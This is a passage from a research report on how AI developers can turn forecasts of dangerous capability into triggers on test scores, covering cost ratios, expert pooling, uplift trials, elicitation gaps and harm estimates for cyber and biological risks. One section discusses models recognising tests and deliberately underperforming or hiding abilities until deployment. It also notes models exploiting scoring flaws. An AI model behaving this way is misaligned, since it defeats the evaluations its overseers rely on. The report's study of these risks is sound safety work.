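The calculation has errors in both directions. It counts only additional attempts. If attackers who were already active also used the model, and their success rate against large companies rose from 50 to 60 per cent, ransomware alone would cost another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders. If better defences removed three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The paper does not yet simulate these uncertainties. It gives only single values, and the quantile rule needs a distribution to find the 10 per cent quantile.

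In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) proposed building the uncertainty in from the start. Their method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the ones that feed into it. As an illustration, they broke phishing down into measurable parts, such as the realism of messages, the choice of victims and the volume of attacks. They also considered AI-assisted countermeasures. They did not propose a threshold, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the 32-step rung. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, and went on to estimate total harm.

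A network is attractive mainly because new evidence changes its forecast in a predictable way. In the invented example, there is a 15.9 per cent chance that danger begins below 60. Suppose that models at 60 have been in wide use for a year without visible serious harm, and that any such harm would have had an even chance of going unnoticed. Bayes' rule then reduces the 15.9 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and the trigger for a cost ratio of 9 rises from 57.2 to 60.5. If the harm had been almost certain to go unnoticed, the year without visible harm would have barely changed the forecast.

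### Asking experts

Where records are missing, modellers rely on judgement. SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experts choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their numbers privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates.

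Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists to forecast how more capable AI models would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Of the 43 they approached, nine took part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and an explanation for each of the 50 estimates. The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical models became more capable. Thresholds usually concern models more capable than today's, so developers most need forecasts at the capability levels where the forecasts are least certain.

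The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as one might expect if they knew that well-informed colleagues held different views. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts were no less confident even when their estimates were far from everyone else's.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, as a cheaper alternative to a human panel. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of open-ended quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimates of total risk were also much more skewed, with a heavier tail of very bad outcomes. A developer who replaced the human panel with the simulated one would probably set a later trigger, especially at a high cost ratio.

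Some procedures give more weight to experts with better records. The organisers ask questions to which they already know the answers, then give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as the experts said they would. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits Roger Cooke's 1991 work with formalising this, and notes that structured methods of this kind are standard in high-stakes fields. SaferAI instead gives every expert the same weight. For dangerous AI capabilities, the questions with known answers would have to come from neighbouring subjects, such as past cyberattacks or earlier test results, and skill at answering them may not carry over.

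### Pooling experts without losing the tails

Suppose two experts forecast the danger level on the invented index with normal distributions centred on 62 and 78, each with a standard deviation of 6. A developer can combine the forecasts by averaging their quantiles, taking the midpoint between the two 10 per cent quantiles and doing the same for every other quantile. Or it can form a mixture, which averages the experts' probabilities and gives each expert a 50 per cent chance of being right.

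| Forecast | 10% quantile | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Expert centred on 62 | 54.3 | 48.0 |
| Expert centred on 78 | 70.3 | 64.0 |
| Average of the quantiles | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| Mixture | 56.9 | 49.7 |

Averaging the quantiles produces a forecast centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 6, which does not reflect the disagreement between the experts. The mixture is also centred on 70, but its standard deviation is 10 because it includes that disagreement. A developer with a cost ratio of 99 who averaged the quantiles would set the trigger at 56.0, believing there was a 1 per cent chance that danger had already begun. Under the mixture, the chance at that point is 8 per cent.

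SaferAI's method combines the experts' estimates as a mixture, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. This matters when several quantities are multiplied. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will double each of four quantities and another expects no change. Taking all four values from one randomly chosen expert gives a 50 per cent chance of a sixteenfold increase in harm, whereas choosing an expert at random for each quantity would reduce that chance to one in sixteen.

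The drawback of a mixture is that one person can determine the trigger. Suppose nine of ten experts share the original invented forecast and the tenth centres the same curve on 40. At a cost ratio of 9, the dissenter lowers the trigger from 57.2 to 49.3. At a ratio of 99, the trigger falls from 46.7 to 27.2, and halving the dissenter's weight because of a poor record raises it only to 31.5. A developer should find out why the tenth expert disagrees before adjusting the weights. The discussion round may clear up a misunderstanding, but if the tenth expert has seen a route to harm that the others overlooked, they may want to revise their forecasts.

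Even a careful mixture can understate the extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its ranges describe uncertainty about averages and probably underestimate total risk where harm has fat tails, and it recommends modelling such risks separately. The curves it fits to the experts' answers also assign zero probability to values beyond fixed end points.

### Why biology has no number yet

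Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a threshold. In cybersecurity, modellers can check their estimates against breach reports and known flaws. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed the success rate, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can make their guesses more consistent, but they have no record to test them against.

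Biology also has no equivalent of the 32-step network test. The authors divided an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Models already do very well on tests of the information needed for planning. The hardest stages involve materials and practical skill, and there are few good tests for these. Success at the easy stages helps an attacker little if they still fail at the hard ones. Anterola and colleagues warned against relying on this difficulty for long, because laboratory automation and biological design software are making the physical stages easier.

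The paper does describe a possible future threshold. It would take effect when the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success passed a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling, with the increase concentrated in the hardest stages. If that level were a doubling, a developer would act once there was a 10 per cent chance that the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9 in this report's terms. The paper doesn't explain why it chose the 90th percentile.

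One can also ask experts about the overall risk instead of each stage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Taken at face value, the difference is about 1,200 expected deaths a year. A broad question lets experts consider routes to harm that a list of stages would miss, but it makes it harder to see where they disagree. The forecasts also cover only two capability levels, so they cannot show where between them the risk becomes unacceptable.

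### What trials with people have found

An uplift trial compares people who have access to AI with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one run in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two groups. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

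Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The estimated range includes both no benefit and a doubling, so a developer could not use the trial to rule out that AI had reached a threshold of twofold uplift.

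*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In the study, 57 novices attempted difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

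The two results are compatible, since answering a question about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and more experienced users might have gained more. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed some obstacles a real attacker would face.

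Such results can be out of date by the time they are published. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended, so most of the sessions used older models. If models gained one point a month on the invented index, they would have gained about eight points between the first session and publication, nearly two thirds of the safety margin at a cost ratio of 9. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills were all improving. A null result from such a trial is evidence that the danger level lies above the models tested, but it gives little indication of how far above.

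### How well forecasters have done

Nobody has observed the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, so we can't check how accurate forecasts of it are. The closest forecasts we can check are those of test scores and trial results, and some have been too high and others too low.

In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted AI progress. Both groups underestimated it, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

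Before Hong and colleagues' results came out, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. Chance could explain the error for the internet group but not for the AI group. If the AI group's true rate had been 27 per cent, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of experts in biosecurity or virology.

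People who underestimate progress on tests expect models to reach a given capability later than they will. This leaves a developer with less time than it thought, but it doesn't change where danger begins on the index. People who overestimate how much a capable model helps a novice set the danger level too low, which would make a developer more cautious than the evidence justified. However, a single trial with mid-2025 models is weak grounds for raising every forecast of the danger level.

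The same forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would coincide with a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, they slightly lowered their estimates of that risk, and their answers moved much closer together. This narrows the pooled forecast and so raises the trigger, but the higher trigger is justified only if the experts learned something about the danger level rather than just following one another.

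A developer can also learn little about the tails from average errors. It would be more useful to know how often outcomes fell outside forecasters' ranges, but such counts are scarce for AI.

### Scoring a tail forecast

Quantile loss is the usual way to score a forecast of a single quantile. For a 1 per cent quantile q and an outcome D, the penalty is

0.01 × (D − q) if D is above q, and 0.99 × (q − D) if D is below q.

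This is the developer's own loss from the quantile rule, with an early cost of 0.01 and a late cost of 0.99. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving the value they believe has a 1 per cent chance of being too high.

Reckless forecasts usually score well. Suppose one forecaster always puts the 1 per cent quantile at 46.7 and another at 24.6, the values that the normal and the fat-tailed forecasts gave earlier. If the outcome is 70, their penalties are 0.23 and 0.45, so the first forecaster, who is less cautious, does better. If the outcome is 40, the penalties are 6.63 and 0.15, and the first forecaster loses the advantage gained over 29 outcomes of 70. If outcomes like 40 occur one time in twenty, the cautious forecaster does better in the long run. But there is a 36 per cent chance that none occurs in twenty cases, and the less cautious forecaster would then have the better score.

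Counting failures has the same problem. If the 1 per cent quantiles are correct, it takes 299 independent cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one outcome below them. If forecasters are badly overconfident and the true rate is 5 per cent, it still takes 59. AI forecasting has far fewer independent cases than that, because forecasts for successive models share most of their assumptions and tend to be wrong together.

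A 10 per cent quantile is easier to check than a 1 per cent quantile. Twenty independent forecasts should produce about two failures, and six would be a clear warning that the forecasts are miscalibrated. A developer with a cost ratio of 9 can therefore test its forecasting on test scores and trial results, as long as skill at those carries over to forecasting the danger level. A developer with a ratio of 99 has to rely mostly on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

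## Turning the forecast into a trigger on test scores

The quantile rule places the trigger on a scale of true capability, but a developer sees only test scores. Testers may get less out of a model than a determined user would (the elicitation gap), and luck affects every result. Capability also keeps growing between tests and while the developer puts safeguards in place. The developer therefore has to turn its forecast of the danger level into a forecast of the score its own tests will show when it needs to act.

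### What tests fail to draw out

Much of the recent evidence on the elicitation gap concerns computing budgets. Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, even if it could have solved the task with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were given much larger budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million increased them by 11.7 points. The gains were much smaller on a medical test (0.3 points) and on two software engineering tests whose usual budgets are already large (0.3 and 1.3 points). On the mathematics problems,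 the gain varied between models by about 11 points either way, so a developer needs a range for the gap as well as an average.

The gap is large in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts this figure from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the leading models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the figure has recently doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget raises the figure by as much as six to eight months of progress would at that rate.

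A developer can estimate its own gap by testing at several token budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on its cyber-attack tests. If each doubling adds one point on the invented index, a user who uses 16 times as many tokens as the testers did would get 4 more points out of the model. This estimate holds only while each doubling keeps adding the same amount. AISI saw no levelling off up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, but scores on the medical test levelled off within the usual budget.

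Money accounts for only part of the gap between test scores and what attackers could do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so an attacker with better tools might gain more. They also found that repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. People who break into networks usually find out whether an attempt has worked, so a test that withholds this information may understate what they could do. Developers try to close the gap. For example, OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for tests with the best available tools on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

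For some capabilities the gap may be close to zero. Google does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can judge its models' ability in AI research partly by how much they speed up its own work. It does not assume this about misuse, where others may try much harder than its testers.

The gap also seems to grow as models improve. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and that measured progress over the past year was about 60 per cent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. So a correction estimated on last year's models is probably too small for this year's.

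### Random error in the score

METR uses a similar measure for software, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. Testers find it by running the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the doubling time of about 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results.

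The interval is so wide because the best models now complete most of the tasks, and few of the tasks are long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the same difficulty. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so the error is mostly underestimation, which is the dangerous kind. By November 2026, models were still getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

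AISI keeps the small budget for its trend partly because models succeed too often with a larger one for the calculation to work. A restricted test gives comparable scores but has a larger elicitation gap, so a developer could use a restricted test to track growth and a test with a larger budget to decide whether to act.

Scores that combine many tests are steadier. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. But a general index is a less direct guide to any particular danger.

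### Growth before the safeguards are running

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year, a little over one a month. It rises in jumps because developers release models one at a time. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro had seven weeks earlier, and Claude Fable 5 added only 0.8 points in the next seven weeks.

Forecasts of the pace have been poor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. A developer who expected 6 points of growth at the first pace would have seen 10 at the second. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for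 Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

The trigger has to allow time for the interval between tests, the evaluation itself, managers' review of the results, and engineers' work to get the safeguards working. METR typically needs one to two weeks for an evaluation, and publication can take longer. Capability can also rise without a new model release, as when a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one on AISI's attack tests.

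### The corrected trigger

In the invented example, the danger level D has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that the developer expects an elicitation gap E of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. It expects growth G of 6 points before the safeguards are running, with a standard deviation of 4. Test noise N averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. The score at which the developer would ideally act is

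S = D − E − G − N

The expected corrections subtract in full, so the mean of S is 70 − 4 − 6 = 60. If the errors are independent, their variances add (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

√(10² + 3² + 4² + 3²) = √134 ≈ 11.6

Independent errors often partly cancel, so the total is much less than 10 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 20. At a cost ratio of 19, the trigger is the 5 per cent quantile of S, or 60 − 1.645 × 11.6 ≈ 41.0.

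| Cost ratio r | Trigger on true capability | Trigger on test scores | Trigger on test scores if the standard deviation of D is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 9 | 57.2 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| 19 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 47.4 |
| 99 | 46.7 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| 999 | 39.1 | 24.2 | 36.3 |

Of the 12.6-point drop from 53.6 to 41.0, 10 points correct for the expected gap and growth. By the time the safeguards are running, a determined user can expect to get about 51 points' worth of capability out of a model that scored 41. Only the other 2.6 points are extra caution, added because the corrections are uncertain, so the developer is much less cautious than the drop suggests.

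A developer who allowed separately for a bad case of each error would set a much lower trigger. If they took the 5 per cent worst case for the danger level, the gap, the growth and the noise, and subtracted them all, the trigger would be 27.1. The chance of being late at that trigger is only 0.2 per cent, which would be right for a cost ratio of about 450. Each allowance looks reasonable by itself, but together they imply a cost ratio more than twenty times the intended one.

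By the same arithmetic, better threat research is worth more in this example than perfect tests. If the research halved the standard deviation of D to 5, the trigger at a ratio of 19 would rise from 41.0 to 47.4, and the developer could do without the safeguards for about six months longer. With a normal forecast and this cost ratio, the lowest achievable expected loss is about 2.06 times the early cost times the standard deviation of S. The research would cut this loss from 23.9 to 15.8 times the early cost, so it would be worth up to eight months of needless safeguards. Removing all uncertainty about the gap, the growth and the noise would raise the trigger only to 43.6 and would be worth about three months.

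That comparison depends on the developer knowing the expected gap. If it wrongly assumed that its tests drew out everything the model could do, it would set the trigger 4 points too high, or slightly more, and research on the danger level would not correct the mistake.

### When the errors are connected

Positively correlated errors cancel less if both push S in the same direction. Each such pair adds twice the correlation times the two standard deviations to the variance of S. The errors in the gap and the growth are probably positively correlated, because newer models gain more from larger budgets, so a developer who tests with small budgets will underestimate both. A correlation of 0.5 between them adds 12 to the variance and, at a ratio of 19, lowers the trigger from 41.0 to 40.1.

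Errors correlated with the error in the danger level matter more because the danger level is the most uncertain quantity. Experts who underestimate what good tools can get out of a model may overestimate the danger level and underestimate the gap. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5 in the harmful direction, the standard deviation of S would be 16.3 and the trigger would be 33.1. If the errors were independent, the trigger would be 33.1 only at a cost ratio of 99.

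The trigger should be higher if forecasters reasoned from published scores, for example by noting that models that scored 60 had done no visible harm. Their danger level is then already partly a measured score, so subtracting the full gap would count part of it twice. If the forecast already included the whole gap, and future tests missed the same amount, the trigger would be 45.6.

Averaging repeated tests does not remove an error they share. Averaging four independent tests would halve a standard deviation of 3, but if half the variance came from a flaw they all shared, no number of tests could bring it below 2.1. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a case of this in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual differences between people would change every time horizon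 by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the pace of growth is better known than the level any model has reached.

### How much ten trials can show

Many dangerous-capability tests record only whether the model completes an attack. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Ruling out a success rate of 5 per cent at the same confidence takes 59 straight failures.

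Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the 32-step network attack as below 5 per cent, based on ten failures in ten trials. Ten trials are too few to show that, and the 59 needed would use up to 5.9 billion tokens for a single model, at 100 million tokens per attempt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

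Small samples also make growth hard to see. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. Randomly shuffling the nine successes among all twenty attempts would still give the later version six or more of them 18 per cent of the time.

The rule Anterola and colleagues propose for this attack amounts to acting on the first success. A model with a success rate of zero never succeeds, so a single success puts their lower confidence bound above zero regardless of the number of trials. Calculating the bound therefore adds nothing to checking whether the model has succeeded at least once.

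Acting on the first success is still defensible, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but testers must check that the success is genuine. METR, for example, has several people review runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

More trials make such a tripwire more cautious. If a model's true success rate is 5 per cent, ten trials will set it off 40 per cent of the time, and 59 trials will do so 95 per cent of the time. Anterola and colleagues want developers to fix the number in advance but do not say what it should be. A developer could therefore comply by choosing ten trials and usually miss such a model. A common rule would have to specify a minimum number of trials.

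Raising the required lower bound would make the rule less cautious. For the bound to exceed 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. When acting too late costs more than acting too early, the developer should have to show that the success rate is low. The cost ratio can then determine how much testing is enough. Suppose that danger begins at a success rate of 5 per cent, and that before testing the developer considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After ten failures and no successes, the probability that the true rate is above 5 per cent is still 57 per cent. For a cost ratio of 9, that probability must fall below 10 per cent, which takes 44 straight failures. A ratio of 19 requires 58 and a ratio of 99 requires 89. Good evidence from earlier models would reduce these numbers.

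Partial progress can give an earlier warning than complete successes. A model that usually stops at step 5 of 32 and one that usually stops at step 30 may both fail all ten trials, but the second is much closer to the threshold. A developer that records the average number of steps completed can notice that a model is nearing the threshold before it first completes the task.

### How often to test

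The 6 points of growth in the invented example would suit a developer that tests every four months and needs another four to get its safeguards running. On average, a model crosses the trigger two months before the test that detects it, so the total delay averages six months. Testing every month would reduce that to four and a half months and raise the trigger at a ratio of 19 from 41.0 to about 42.5. Having the safeguards ready in advance would instead raise it to about 45.0, if the uncertainty about growth stayed the same. Preparation helps more than frequent testing here, but engineers then have to do some of the work before anyone knows whether it is needed.

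Faster progress lowers the trigger on test scores but does not change the trigger on true capability. Globaia reports a November 2026 METR estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If growth on the invented index doubled to two points a month, the expected growth correction would be 12 points. If the correction's standard deviation also doubled, the trigger at a ratio of 19 would fall to 31.8.

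Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.2 from May 2025, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last one, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. Staff also informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of testing, and left some headroom in case someone made a model more capable in the following months, either after stealing it or through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service.

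A rule based on effective compute triggers tests sooner when training speeds up, but it can miss gains from better tools. A calendar rule eventually catches those gains, but more growth happens between tests as progress accelerates. Anthropic could also allow less than a fourfold increase in effective compute before retesting if a model was only just below a threshold.

Google fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it. It checks later versions for meaningful gains after further training, and may use lighter early-warning tests to confirm that they remain below a critical level. Its alert thresholds are, in effect, triggers with a growth correction already subtracted. The correction has to cover both the time needed to apply the safeguards and the longest likely gap between assessments.

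METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the EU's Code, suggests lighter tests at points such as each doubling of effective compute. It also has developers forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. This forecast would give both the expected growth and its spread.

### When a model suspects a test

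All of these corrections assume that a model tries equally hard in tests and in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly. One risk scenario in the METR template is a model that hides its abilities until deployment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to a summary by PulseAugur, was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. This concern is about the model's behaviour and does not show that it hid any ability, but it matters for thresholds that cover a model's own misbehaviour.

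Deliberate underperformance would add to the elicitation gap, but a bell curve describes it poorly because most models may hide nothing while a few hide a lot. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model in the invented example is hiding 20 points, the trigger falls from 41.0 to 38.2 at a cost ratio of 19, and from 33.1 to 27.9 at a ratio of 99. Repeating the test would not help, since the model could hide the same ability each time. A developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the model achieves in ordinary work inside the company.

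## Estimating the cost of acting too late

For each kind of disaster, a developer can estimate the late cost, the avoidable harm expected from a month without necessary safeguards, from three numbers:

late cost per month = (added probability per year × cost of the disaster × share the safeguards would prevent) / 12

The developer then adds up the results for each kind of disaster it is worried about. For harm that happens every day, such as online fraud, it can replace the first two numbers with the added damage per year. As in the cost-loss model, a strict calculation would also subtract the month's cost of running the safeguards.

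### Counting only avoidable harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the survey of 46 specialists described earlier, shows how much the last factor can matter. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. AI would therefore add 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the precautions would prevent 0.85 of those points, or about nine tenths. A developer who put the whole 1.25 per cent into the formula would overstate the avoidable risk by almost half.

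A single developer's safeguards would account for less than the full 0.85 points. The specialists assumed that the whole industry would take precautions and keep frontier models proprietary, and no AI company controls the law on DNA sales.

The first number in the formula should cover only marginal risk, leaving out help that criminals can already get elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues report that Amazon's cyber threshold counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which is close to what belongs in the formula.

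An estimate should count only the harm a new model would add, which is easy to confuse with total harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the level at which the study counts economic impact as catastrophic. Even if that is right, many of those attacks would have happened without AI, and safeguards on one new model would not stop the rest.

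### What cybercrime costs

Published estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 of them in *Global Cybercrime Damages* and found that security companies may have inflated some of the largest to attract publicity. For their own estimate, they scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, then added security spending. They estimated that individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose another $200 billion, and defence costs about $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues based their cyber model on the total of about $500 billion (90 per cent interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to price.

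On this estimate, a 1 per cent rise in cybercrime costs $5 billion a year, or $417 million a month. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual rise caused by AI. A developer could therefore act a year too late, at a cost of billions, without the rise showing up in the statistics. Because the developer will probably be unable to measure this cost even afterwards, it has to estimate it from models and expert judgement.

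Large single attacks are rarer, and their costs are less certain. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion at the high end of estimates. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the exceptional exploits such programs need, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so nobody can estimate the cost or probability of such an event from past cases alone.

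### Putting a price on deaths

A developer comparing deaths with lost revenue needs both in the same unit. Economists usually convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth.

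Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites US government guidance from 2022 under which most federal agencies used between $5 million and $9 million. He chose a value of about $7 million in 2020 dollars, which inflation had raised to $8.75 million. Other approaches that he reviewed give much less when applied to the whole world:

| Approach | Value per death |
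|---|---|
| US agencies, adjusted for inflation | $8.75 million |
| $100,000 for each year of life lost | $3 million |
| Four times average world consumption for each year of life lost | $1.5 million |
| Value scaled to each country's income | $1.3 million |

The choice is partly ethical. Scaling by income reflects what people can afford to pay, but it treats a death in a poor country as a smaller loss. Using the American figure everywhere avoids that, but it means assuming that the world would pay money it does not have. In a pandemic the size of COVID-19, which Righetti puts at 30 million deaths, the deaths alone would come to about $260 trillion at the American value and $39 trillion at the lowest one. The world's annual output is about $100 trillion.

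Pandemics also disrupt work, travel and trade. From a study of past pandemics, Righetti derived an economic loss of about $570,000 per death, which would add $17 trillion for 30 million deaths. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement of COVID-19's actual cost. An older model he cites gives a lower estimate of $5 trillion for a pandemic with 14 million deaths, or about 2.5 per cent of world output a year for two years. With either estimate, the value placed on the deaths makes up most of the total cost.

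### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti also estimated the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group. For each of three educational groups, he multiplied the number of people by the shares who could make a virus, would try to, and would not be stopped, and by the chance that the virus would spread. He compared today's risk with the risk in a future where AI enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to do the technical work would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates.

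The table sets these estimates beside those of two larger surveys. Ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| Who estimated | Event | Yearly risk without the AI ability | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| His 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
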